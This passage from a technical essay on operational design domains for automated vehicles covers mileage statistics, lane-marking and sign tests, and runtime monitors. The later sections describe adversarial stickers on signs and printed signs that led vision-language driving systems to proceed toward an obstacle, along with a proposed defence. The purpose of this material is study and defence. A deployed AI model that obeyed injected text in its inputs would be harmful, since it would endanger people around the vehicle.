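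A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. No fleet that large existed at the time. With 2,000 cars on the same schedule, the 275 million miles would take about seven and a half months, but the 11 billion would still take just over 25 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (SAE International, 2020) argues that this kind of estimate relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That objection is fair for a young fleet with two or three fatal crashes, but it doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution. At 11 billion miles they expect about 99 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work reasonably well.

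Narrowing the domain can increase these mileages. Kalra and Paddock used the overall human death rate because they had in mind cars that could drive anywhere, and they note that other kinds of automation need other benchmarks. If human drivers in the domain have a lower death rate, the fleet has to drive further to show that it is as safe as they are. Suppose that human drivers on a certain type of motorway have half the overall death rate. A fleet restricted to those motorways would need to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that it matches them, twice as many as with the overall rate.

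Narrowing the domain makes each mile driven more relevant. If a fleet has driven 300 million miles in all conditions without a death, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one death per 100 million miles. But if only 1 per cent of those miles were in rain at night, the limit for those conditions is one death per million miles, because it rests on just 3 million miles of driving. Excluding rain at night would remove the part of the domain with the least evidence.

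The saving is larger when a developer has to prove something about every part of a domain. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number of representative test cases:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the rate the developer expects to find. The values of *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the risk of a wrong verdict the developer will tolerate. Suppose a detector may miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the developer expects it to miss one in 2,000. With a 5 per cent risk of one kind of wrong verdict and a 20 per cent risk of the other kind, *n* is about 16,000. If a regulator wants this proof for each of the 64 combinations of rain, light and road type, the developer needs about a million test cases. A domain that fixes all three attributes reduces that to 16,000.

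All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same while the miles accumulate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, agrees with Koopman that this is normally wrong, because companies update their software and roads change. It still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. But it prefers to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from their earlier safety work, since nobody builds a car without precautions and relies only on counting its crashes. A narrow domain can help keep the surroundings constant, but it doesn't stop the software from changing.

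### What happens when the car leaves without noticing

So far the car has stayed in its domain. Let *q* be the share of miles that it drives outside without noticing. Then:

total failure rate = (1 − *q*) × rate inside + *q* × rate outside

Suppose the car fails once in 10 million miles inside its domain and once in 10,000 miles outside it, and that *q*, the share of miles driven outside the domain, is 0.1 per cent. The miles inside contribute almost one failure per 10 million miles driven. The miles outside contribute 0.001 × 1/10,000, which is another one per 10 million. The car therefore fails about twice as often as it did in tests inside its domain.

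This is a two-part version of a more general sum. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* calculates a car's accident rate by multiplying the chance of an accident in each possible set of conditions by how often those conditions occur, then adding up the results.

In the example, making the car ten times safer inside its domain would reduce the total only from 2.0 to 1.1 failures per 10 million miles. Cutting *q* to a tenth would have the same effect and may be easier to verify. A company needs 30 million miles without a failure to show that the inside rate is below one in 10 million. It can show that *q* is below 0.1 per cent if reviewers watch recordings of 3,000 randomly chosen miles and find no unnoticed exits. The reviewers must be able to recognise an exit, which is difficult with black ice, for example. Exits also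 come in clusters, so 3,000 miles from a dry month would be weak evidence about winter.

Narrowing the domain can make *q* larger, because ordinary changes in weather or traffic then take the car outside it more often. Suppose a car fails twice per 10 million miles inside a wide domain and once per 10,000 miles outside it, and *q* is 0.01 per cent. Its total is 2.1 failures per 10 million miles. The company then excludes rain, which halves the inside rate, but the car fails to detect drizzle so often that *q* rises to 0.1 per cent. The new total is 2.0, so excluding every rainy trip has reduced failures by only 5 per cent.

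That result is too pessimistic if the car can handle drizzle. Suppose its makers trained and tested it in moderate rain but declared it only for dry roads, and it fails once in a million miles in drizzle. The total is then only 1.01. It is therefore safest to train a system on a wider range of conditions than it will operate in, so that the declared domain lies well within what the car can do. A maker that trains only on the conditions it declares gets a simpler system but has no such margin.

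The formula leaves out exits that the car notices. These carry some risk too, as do false alarms, because the car has to slow down or stop somewhere.

### Surprises nobody listed

Even a car that never leaves its declared domain can meet something its makers did not anticipate. Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that repeatedly driving a car and fixing the failures found might not make it safe enough, depending on how many different kinds of surprise there are.

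Suppose cars in two places each encounter a surprise about once every 20,000 miles. The first place has 50 kinds of surprise, each occurring about once in a million miles, and the second has 50,000 kinds, each occurring about once in a billion miles. If a company drives 10 million miles in each place and fixes every problem it finds, it will almost certainly encounter all 50 kinds in the first place, but only about 500 of the 50,000 in the second. In the second place, 99 per cent of the surprises therefore remain, and the cars are hardly any safer. Statisticians call this second pattern a heavy tail, because a large share of the total comes from events that are each extremely rare.

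One argument for narrow domains is that a fence or motorway barrier removes whole categories of surprises, including ones nobody has imagined. If there are no pedestrians on the road, for example, the car doesn't have to recognise pedestrians in unusual costumes. This argument is strong for physical barriers but weaker for written limits, because a rule against "unusual objects" excludes nothing unless the car can recognise an unusual object. Low speed removes few surprises, but it gives the car more time to stop and makes a collision less severe.

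In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) discuss events that engineers know about but seldom see. Dangerous events are rare, and so many variables describe each one that two examples may have little in common. In their 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, they call this the underlying cause of problems in perception, prediction, decision-making and testing, and say it particularly hinders deep learning.

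Narrowing the domain can make this worse. If people walk onto a motorway only once in 100,000 miles, a million miles of motorway data contain about ten examples, far too few to train a pedestrian detector, even though a person on a motorway is in great danger. The remedy is again to add training data from outside the domain, such as examples of pedestrians on city streets.

Simulation can help with testing for rare events. The driving intelligence test mentioned above uses importance sampling, in which testers make dangerous situations more common and then correct for the change. Suppose a car cuts in sharply in one of every 100,000 simulated encounters. Testers raise this to one in ten and count each resulting accident as 1/10,000 of an accident, which lets them estimate the same accident rate from far fewer runs. However, somebody has to put the dangerous situation into the simulator and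 know roughly how often it really occurs, so the technique doesn't help with unforeseen events.

A related objection is that the written description may not capture what its writers intended. In *Mind the gaps* (2020), Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues describe a gap between what people intend an autonomous system to do and what engineers manage to specify. They attribute it partly to the complexity of the surroundings and partly to handing over decisions that people used to make with judgement. The imaginary shuttle's ban on other red octagons is a small example. The people who wrote it wanted to exclude anything the camera might mistake for a stop sign, which could include a round red logo, but they could not write that as a test that a surveyor could apply.

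*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) defines an open context as an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is complex, unpredictable or changes over time. Narrowing the domain can reduce complexity and unpredictability, but it does less to address change over time. For example, a domain that listed only cars, cyclists and pedestrians became incomplete when electric scooters arrived in cities.

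Loba and colleagues conclude that incidents are inevitable on real roads, and that developers should start the argument for a car's safety at the beginning of the design, strengthen it with each revision, and keep monitoring and updating it after launch. They also warn against collecting evidence before writing the argument, because developers then tend to fit the argument to whatever evidence they have. For a domain, this advice means treating the description as a forecast that someone has to keep checking, which is easier when the domain is narrower because there is less to forecast.

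### Building an envelope around the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the same idea a more general form. He borrows the word "envelope" from robotics, where it means the space within which a robot can work. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which hot water and a few simple movements are enough, rather than a robot that washes plates at a sink as a person does. Floridi calls this enveloping, and he argues that driverless cars will succeed to the extent that people make the roads suitable for them, rather than because the cars become intelligent.

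Scott Robbins applies this to opaque systems in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2020). Many people want machine-learning systems to explain their decisions. Robbins argues that society would lose useful systems if it insisted on this, and that people should instead confine such systems to settings where they can do their job without causing harm. To do so, people need to know a system's training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries, but not how it gets from input to output.

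His argument is strong where the boundaries are physical. We can know that a robot in a locked cage cannot hit a passer-by without understanding its control program. A car on a public road is harder to confine, because a written domain does not prevent its camera from receiving images outside that domain. The statistics above also apply inside the boundary, so a company with an opaque model still has to test it there.

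Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people need not choose between useful systems and understandable ones, and that developers should build models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start. Her main example was predicting reoffending, where simple models do about as well as opaque ones. Simple models that recognise pedestrians in camera images are much harder to find, so her argument applies less strongly to cars.

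Floridi worries that if people redesign the world to suit machines, they may end up having to adapt to it themselves. For example, a street where people may cross only at gates would be easier for an automated car to handle but worse for pedestrians.

### Domains for general AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining operational design domains for AI systems in general, including large models such as GPT-3. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a model with no stated use, because it has too many possible uses. Similarly, aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf's operational design domains describe the application, the people involved, how harm could occur, legally protected groups, and the assets at stake. Assessors check combinations of these elements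 for hazards, such as a skin cancer classifier that misses tumours on skin tones missing from its training data.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to enforceable limits by proposing an "operational envelope" for AI agents that carry out business tasks. The envelope includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold, and relevant regulations. A certificate ties the test evidence to one version of the agent, so evidence about an old version doesn't automatically carry over to a new one.

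The reasoning about matching data and about leakage also applies to these systems. Limits on actions are the easiest to carry over, because software can block a payment much as a route planner can exclude a street. Limits on subject matter are harder, because no instrument measures the topic of a conversation as a rain gauge measures rainfall. The value of *q* is also harder to estimate than it is for cars, because rain falls regardless of a car's sensors, while people often try to talk an AI system into doing things outside its intended use.

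## Experiments with signs, lane markings and clutter

Researchers can measure how much a condition affects a car's errors by changing only that condition, such as the width of a lane line or the wording of a sign, and recording how the camera system responds. Lane markings suit this method well because a crew can lay several versions of the same line and drive past all of them on the same day.

### Lane markings on a test track

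*Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2024) reports tests that a Texas A&M team ran for the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT). The team laid out panels of white marking on a closed course in Texas and drove past them with a research camera, by day and by night. They varied the width of the lines, the gaps between them, and their retroreflectivity, which is how strongly a marking reflects headlight beams back towards the car. They then marked the true position of the lines in the images by hand and compared it with the output of a lane-detection algorithm.

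They scored the algorithm by combining precision, the share of reported lines that are really there, with recall, the share of real lines that the algorithm finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means that the algorithm found every line and reported no false ones.

| Marking | F1 by day | F1 at night |
|---|---|---|
| 10-foot lines with 30-foot gaps | 0.72 | 0.87 |
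| 10-foot lines with 40-foot gaps | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| First material, 4 inches wide | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| First material, 6 inches wide | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Second material, 4 inches wide | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Second material, 6 inches wide | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Dimmest panels, 4 inches wide | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Brightest panels, 4 inches wide | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Shorter gaps made the largest difference, especially at night. Brightness mattered much less. The brightest panels reflected about thirteen times as much light from the headlights as the dimmest, but the night score rose only from 0.79 to 0.82. The 6-inch lines scored worse than the 4-inch lines in daylight, which surprised the researchers. However, all the 6-inch panels were in one stretch of the course and the 4-inch panels were in two others, so the location may account for some of the difference.

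The algorithm also detected lanes better at night than by day in every row. On these figures, a developer who restricted a lane-keeping feature to daylight to make lane detection easier would have kept the harder conditions. Darkness may still be worth excluding because of pedestrians, but pedestrian detection errors are tested separately.

Contrast, the brightness of a line relative to the road around it, seems to matter more than the brightness of the line alone. Pike and colleagues review an earlier study for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program, which found that a line 2.5 times as bright as its surroundings was usually detected reliably. The research behind Austroads' *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020), a report for the road agencies of Australia and New Zealand, included trials on and off public roads. According to Austroads' *Road marking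 practice to support new and future vehicles*, the research found that contrast was critical, and that line width, lane width and line continuity also affected detection.

Sun glare interfered with detection more than worn paint did in several of these experiments. In the US highway programme's study, it reduced detection confidence more than any other factor. In a European test of lane departure warnings, also reviewed by Pike and colleagues, the warnings worked 99 per cent of the time on main roads by day and by night, but 92 per cent at night in rain and 50 per cent when the sun was very low and straight ahead. These results are good evidence for a limit on sun height, like the one in the imaginary shuttle's domain.

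Pike and colleagues tested the effect of glare on US 290, a highway near Houston, by driving east into the morning sun and west away from it. With glare, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.67 where each white line had a black one behind it, and from 0.62 to 0.60 where the white lines had black borders. The two directions are separate carriageways with different paint, so the sun may not explain the whole difference.

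### What production cars did with the markings

Different lane markings hardly changed a camera system's confidence scores in tests near Moorhead, Minnesota. Crews painted eight segments of a test road with different combinations of line length, gap and black contrast. Researchers then drove over them with a camera system from Mobileye, a major supplier to carmakers. The system gives a confidence score for each line, and nearly every score was 0.96 or 0.97. On a nearby motorway, repainting a worn line raised the average only from 0.967 to 0.970. The system did detect longer lines from further away.

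The team then tested four 2022 models on 37 stretches of ordinary road around Minneapolis. The Ford Explorer, Tesla Model Y and Toyota RAV4 could steer to stay in the lane, while the Toyota 4Runner only warned of lane departures. These are all driver assistance systems, so the results apply only indirectly to driverless cars, which may also use detailed maps and laser sensors. MnDOT's *pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) summarises the result: "The system either worked or not." The department found no evidence that line width, contrast pattern or the ratio of line to gap affected how these systems performed.

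The two sets of results are compatible if a car needs only a certain quality of detection to steer. Above that threshold, better paint would make no difference that an observer in the car could see. It may still provide a margin when rain or glare makes detection worse, which is one reason to prefer markings that score well. Pike and colleagues recommended 6-inch lines partly to keep the systems working across a range of conditions and throughout the life of the paint, although their results on width were mixed.

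Most problems on the road occurred where a lane line ended or led elsewhere. Cars drifted towards exit ramps and turning lanes, and sometimes drove into them, when no dotted line continued across the opening. Dotted lines produced a statistically significant improvement in lane position at exit ramps but not at left-turn lanes, possibly because many of the gaps at left-turn lanes were short and the road was straight.

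Some lines were clear but meant for other traffic. At one large junction, dotted guide lines for vehicles turning out of a side street crossed the path of the test cars. The Ford's system switched itself off, and the Tesla jerked so much that the driver took over. Near MnRoad, a pavement research site beside a motorway, the Tesla and the RAV4 followed an edge line towards barriers when they should have crossed a broken line to stay on the open road. A domain that requires "clear lane markings" includes both places, even though the clarity of the wrong lines contributed to these failures.

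The cars also differed in how well they detected lane markings. On one stretch of motorway, the RAV4 had so much trouble finding the lines, by day and by night, that the driver had to steer, while the Ford and the Tesla drove normally. A road agency therefore cannot certify a road as readable by cars in general, only report which cars could read it on the day of the test.

Road markings also disrupted lane-keeping systems in Australia. iMOVE Australia (2020) summarises a trial by the toll-road company Transurban, in which seven production cars covered 5,500 km of motorway in south-east Queensland. Emergency bays, dashed lines and the stick-on markings used at roadworks caused the systems to disengage. Disengaging is the safer response if the driver is watching, but a driverless car might have to stop in traffic at each of these places.

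### Speed signs in production cars

Cars in the Transurban trial performed even worse on electronic speed signs, misreading or failing to read them 65 per cent of the time on open road and 95 per cent of the time in tunnels. Some cars combined the camera with a stored map of speed limits, but the maps were sometimes wrong too. The trial report dates from April 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about a car built this year. They also count missed signs and misread signs together. A car that misses a sign shows no new limit or keeps the old one, while a car that misreads 60 as 80 has a wrong limit that looks correct.

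Flicker that drivers cannot see is one reason cameras miss LED signs. The signs flash many times a second, and a camera's exposure may be shorter than the dark part of each cycle. If a sign flashes 100 times a second and is lit for 2 milliseconds of every 10, a camera with a 5-millisecond exposure will capture the sign unlit in 3 frames out of 10. At 200 flashes a second, the same exposure covers a complete cycle, so every frame catches some light.

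Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices* reports broad industry support for electronic signs to flash at least 200 times a second, at least on signs that set rules, such as speed limits. Even at that rate, a sign could still look dark to a camera in bright sun, when cameras use shorter exposures. With an exposure of 1 millisecond and a sign lit for a fifth of the time, the sign would be dark in 6 frames out of 10. *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden, 2020) proposes criteria that road agencies can use to design and test electronic signs for cars that read them.

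Austroads recommends that ordinary signs be consistent in design and position, and be maintained so that they stay visible and legible. Position matters because a car has to determine which traffic a sign applies to as well as read it. If a 60 km/h sign for an exit ramp stands close to the main carriageway, a car in a 100 km/h lane can read the sign correctly and still slow down by mistake. A test that checks only whether the system read the number would record this as a success.

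### Altered signs

Researchers have also altered signs to find out what the models depend on. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and others showed that stickers could prevent a vision model from recognising a stop sign that a driver would still recognise. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed signs had consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. These results suggested that a person would need little more than a printer to stop cars from reading signs correctly.

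Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested that idea on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced three published attacks, including the 2018 sticker method, each in two versions. They drove towards the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, each tested three times.

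In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every run. In the other two, which involved the same car and stop signs, it failed every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, where the targets were mostly academic models. One of the two successful attacks was the sticker method, which had worked against an unfamiliar model only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original tests.

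Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four. The low test speed also favours the cars, because a car approaching from 50 metres has about 22 seconds to recognise a sign at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph.

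The researchers also found that some cars stored signs they had recognised. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, and dropped it from memory only after passing its position. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment the car might detect it.

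Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without memory resisted every attack on its stop sign recognition, while the car that two attacks defeated had memory. The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

### From recognition accuracy to dangerous errors

With a memory of this kind, a car may rarely miss a sign even if its model scores poorly on single images. Suppose a car gets *n* independent chances to recognise a stop sign as it approaches, and misses it with probability *m* each time. If one recognition is enough, the car misses the sign altogether with probability *mⁿ*. If the model misses the sign in half the images (*m* = 0.5) and the car gets 10 chances, that probability is about one in a thousand.

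False signs, by contrast, become more likely as the car takes more images. If the model detects a stop sign that isn't there with probability *f* in each image, the car will store a false sign over *n* images with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A rate of 1 per cent per image becomes almost 10 per cent over ten images. Two models with the same accuracy per image can therefore behave very differently in a car if one tends to miss signs and the other tends to detect false ones.

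Both formulas assume that the errors are independent, which they often are not. A branch that covers the sign in the first image probably covers it in the next one too. With ten images per approach and a per-image miss rate of 50 per cent, the system would miss the sign about once in a thousand approaches if the errors were independent, but once in two if the sign was completely hidden for the whole of half the approaches and detected in every image of the rest.

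The average also doesn't show which signs the car misreads. Suppose a car reads 99 per cent of 1,000 signs correctly, and 20 of the signs are stop signs. The ten errors would have little effect on safety if they all involved parking signs, but if they all involved stop signs, the car would have misread half of them.

A missed stop sign causes a crash only if it coincides with something else, such as crossing traffic. Suppose a car passes one stop sign per mile and misses one in 10,000, a map corrects 99 of every 100 misses, and one junction in 20 has crossing traffic. The car then enters a junction in front of other traffic about once in 20 million miles. A temporary stop sign put up that morning won't be on the map, so for such signs the rate is one in 200,000 encounters, even though the car recognizes both kinds equally well. To calculate the rate of dangerous errors, a developer also needs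 to know how often the map corrects a miss and how often there is crossing traffic, and has to repeat the calculation for each part of the domain where these differ.

### When a standard sign helps

Standardising signs reduces the variation in what the camera records, which makes recognition more reliable only if the model relies on the features that the standard fixes. People recognise a stop sign by its shape, colour and word. The stickers in the 2018 experiment left enough of these features for a driver to recognise the sign, but the model failed, so it must have depended on something that the stickers disturbed.

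LED signs can cause the same problem without an attacker. Two signs can look identical to drivers even though one flickers too slowly for cameras to read it. A standard that specifies only the visible design omits the flicker rate, which determines whether the car can read the sign.

Models can also rely on what usually appears with a sign. If nearly every stop sign in the training images stands on a post beside a junction, the model may use the post and the junction as clues. It would then do well on the standard signs in the test set but worse on a sign held by a road worker. More pictures of ordinary stop signs would not reveal this problem, so engineers have to separate the features, for example by photographing the same sign without its post, or the same post with a different sign.

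An entry such as "four standard stop signs" in a written domain therefore describes the road more than what the software needs. It becomes a useful limit once engineers have shown that their model recognises signs that meet the standard, including signs with some wear.

### Printed text read as an instruction

Some developers hope to handle rare situations with vision-language models, which take in both images and text and respond in words. A model with general knowledge of the world might be able to interpret a scene that no driving data set includes. However, researchers have found that these models may also follow written instructions that appear in the images.

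*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs designed to change a model's decisions. One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. The signs were added to driving images that had not been used to design them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, DriveLM made the intended wrong decision 82 per cent of the time with a sign and 2 per cent without one. With InternVL, an open model, the figures were 51 and 33 per cent, so the signs had less effect.

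The researchers then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot vehicle, with a second vehicle blocking its way, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in about 4 per cent of the images without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the vehicle ahead and 93 per cent with a sign beside the path. In one case the model's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the words "proceed onward" on the sign as evidence that it was safe to go.

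In two of the examples, a hand-held sign failed to mislead DriveLM, which correctly stopped for pedestrians. Signs designed to mislead therefore exaggerate the danger from text that is there by chance. The experiments also used research set-ups with general-purpose models, and a production car may have separate software that brakes for an obstacle whatever the language model outputs.

Ignoring all text would be a poor defence, because some of it is useful. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models with both helpful and misleading text. The words "turn right" might direct a car around a roadblock, belong to a parking sign, or lead the car off a cliff. The models could read well but often made little use of what they saw when planning. Those with better spatial perception followed misleading text more readily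 than helpful warnings.

The two main test sets were 250 image-editing cases and 100 tasks for a household robot, so they are only indirect evidence about driving. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Chang and colleagues counted a model as misled when its plan was closer to the injected instruction than to the user's, but such a plan is not necessarily dangerous.

One proposed defence uses a separate agent to judge visible text before another agent makes decisions. In tests, this preserved more than 95 per cent of the correct responses to helpful text and reduced the success rate of misleading text to about 3 per cent. Six existing defences had mostly made the models ignore useful warnings. The lower rate would be a large improvement, but a car in a city passes so much text that some misleading text could still affect its decisions.

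A limited domain could help here if somebody controls the text in it. The operator of the imaginary shuttle could survey every poster in the business park and allow only instructions from a known list. Burbano and colleagues similarly think authentication works only where the set of trusted parties is closed and well defined. On a public street, that set would include neither a police officer with a handwritten notice nor a prankster.

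### Ordinary clutter

Deliberate attacks are a poor guide to the risk from everyday clutter, because attackers look for the rare images that cause failures. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often a car will meet such an image by accident, for example on a shop's poster. In their comparison with earlier studies of injected text, Chang and colleagues list none that included natural cues.

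Wang and colleagues' memory test can also serve as an experiment on occlusion, where one object blocks the view of another. A delivery van stopping in front of a sign after the car has detected it is almost equivalent to a researcher hiding the sign. Three of the four cars would probably handle this, if the test result also holds while they are moving, and the fourth would not. The sign in the test was fully visible and then fully hidden, so the test does not cover a sign that stays half hidden behind leaves as the car approaches.

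None of the experiments on signs and markings described above varied the number of other objects in view, so a developer cannot use them to set a limit for the shuttle's clutter row, such as a maximum number of posters per 100 metres, or to tell whether such a number would be the right measure. A street with thirty dull posters may be easier for the system than one with a single red octagon. A vision-language model might be affected most by a white notice with two words on it, which a survey of shapes and colours would miss. Until somebody measures these effects on the system in question, a developer can exclude particular objects that have caused errors, but has little basis for a general limit on clutter.

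### Interactions between conditions

In the marking experiments, the effect of one factor varied with other conditions, so testing factors one at a time can mislead. Reducing the gap between lines from 40 to 30 feet raised the algorithm's score by 0.07 in daylight and by 0.14 at night, so a team that tested only by day would have measured half the night-time benefit. On US 290, glare was associated with a fall of 0.21 for one contrast pattern and only 0.02 for another.

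Headlamps are a clearer example. On their own, high and low beams made no significant difference to lane detection on the closed course, with average scores of 0.795 and 0.800. But Pike and colleagues found that the effect of the beam depended on the marking material, which a comparison of the two averages would miss. It may also have depended on the gap between lines, though the evidence for that was weaker.

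Combined conditions can also be much worse than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a system misses one sign in 1,000 normally, two in 1,000 in rain, and two in 1,000 in low sun. If the effects multiply, it will miss four in 1,000 when rain and low sun occur together. But a wet road reflects low sun into the camera, and drops on the windscreen scatter it, so the real figure could be 50 in 1,000, which testing each condition separately would not reveal.

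The studies of altered signs have the same gap. Wang and colleagues tested only in sunshine, at 5 mph and with no other traffic, so their results don't show whether a sticker that failed to fool a car would fool it at dusk, at 30 mph, with the sign partly behind a lorry.

Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. Pike and colleagues had 36 combinations from two gap lengths, six kinds of panel and three lighting conditions, on a dry course with straight lanes. Adding wet surfaces and sun or headlamp glare, each either present or absent, would make 144.

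## Tests of whether a car can tell it has left its domain

A limit on rain, glare or worn paint protects a car only if the car's software detects a breach of that limit early enough to respond. This ability determines *q* in the leakage formula from the theory section, which is the share of miles that a car drives outside its domain without detecting it.

Loba and colleagues divide the problem into three steps for automated trucks that run between freight hubs. The developer has to show that the truck classifies each condition correctly, recognises the result as an ODD exit, and then carries out the stopping manoeuvre. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only about 86 per cent of the time. To check classification after launch, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall.

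### How runtime monitors work

The simplest runtime monitor measures an attribute, such as rain, visibility or satellite-derived position, and compares it with the declared limit. Engineers can verify the rules for these comparisons line by line, but the monitor covers only attributes that equipment on board measures. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their domain required clear weather, but the images came with no weather data, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle and could not detect fog.

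Other monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs by comparing each new image with the training data. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and variety of pixel values in every training image, and flagged any new image with an extreme value on any of the four. More elaborate versions use a neural network to turn each image into a long list of numbers, then estimate how common similar lists are among the training images.

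A monitor can also use signals from the perception model itself, such as its confidence score. Another signal is whether the model's answers agree when it is run several times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. These methods can catch errors in ordinary-looking images, but a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Engineers can use a vision-language model to identify driving conditions in the camera image. They can make it check for a new condition by rewriting the prompt, without collecting images and training a detector.

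### Asking vision-language models to name the conditions

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues tested four vision-language models on 232 road concepts from the ISO standard and their own development work. They chose ten images for each concept, all showing it clearly and most taken in daylight. The concepts included signs, markings, scenery, weather and "trigger conditions", such as a sign that has become hard to read. The table gives recall, the percentage of images for which the model named the right concept.

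| Category | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 68 | 72 | 62 | 46 |
| Scenery | 74 | 75 | 68 | 51 |
| Signs | 74 | 72 | 67 | 57 |
| Trigger conditions | 69 | 72 | 65 | 26 |
| Weather | 72 | 69 | 77 | 32 |
| All | 72 | 73 | 67 | 45 |

No category appears solved. The weather row is based on only 120 images, so the differences between the top three models in that row could be due to chance. Within the categories, the models performed worse on rare markings and small areas of surface damage than on the general layout of the road.

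The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two best models. Given a plain list of all 232 concepts, GPT-4o recognised 40 per cent. With five specialist prompts, each asking for step-by-step reasoning about one category, it reached 73 per cent in the prompt tests. Recall fell to 22 per cent when the model had to identify the type of road first, because a mistake about the road could rule out the right answer. The best method used about 24,000 tokens of text per image and sent each image five times, which is a lot of computing for a moving car.

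Because each image had only one label, the researchers could not count false alarms in this test. They measured those on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes with broader and more common categories. Gemini found 98 per cent of the labelled items, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92 per cent, and 18 per cent of its reports were wrong.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 73 per cent is too low for a car to rely on, but good enough to help people audit a route beforehand. Newer models may well do better, but a car also has to recognise these conditions at night, through a dirty lens, and from images nobody has selected for clarity.

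### Joining the conditions to the model's uncertainty

A car that can recognise fog also needs an estimate of how much the fog raises the risk of an accident. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to provide this for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions like fog, lighting, wet ground and speed. They then turn these causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. Experts set the initial probabilities, and simulation results can refine them. The network also includes the perception model's uncertainty, measured by Monte Carlo dropout, and how well the training and test data cover the relevant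 scenarios.

During the drive, the software enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which returns a confidence score. The same model uncertainty can therefore lead to different scores in sunshine and fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran this method in a driving simulator as a proof of concept, but did not report how often a low score preceded a real failure.

Somebody has to check domain boundaries learned from simulated drives, because the resulting rules can contradict each other. In one published set, the same readings from a car doing 60 km/h with no rain can satisfy one rule that puts the car inside the domain and another that puts it outside.

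*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that uses a perception model's own record to learn the conditions in which it tends to fail. The researchers run an object detector on labelled driving images, note where it fails, and group the images by weather, type of street, time of day and measures such as contrast. One group might centre on clear weather, a city street, daytime and a contrast of 0.67, with few failures. The closer a new image is to a group's centre, the more strongly it belongs to that group, and the monitor warns when the image resembles groups in which the detector often failed. Salvi and colleagues report that this improved safety more than existing monitors did on the same data, without making the system less available. An engineer can also read the groups and use them to redraw the declared domain, which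 is much harder with a monitor that outputs only a score.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

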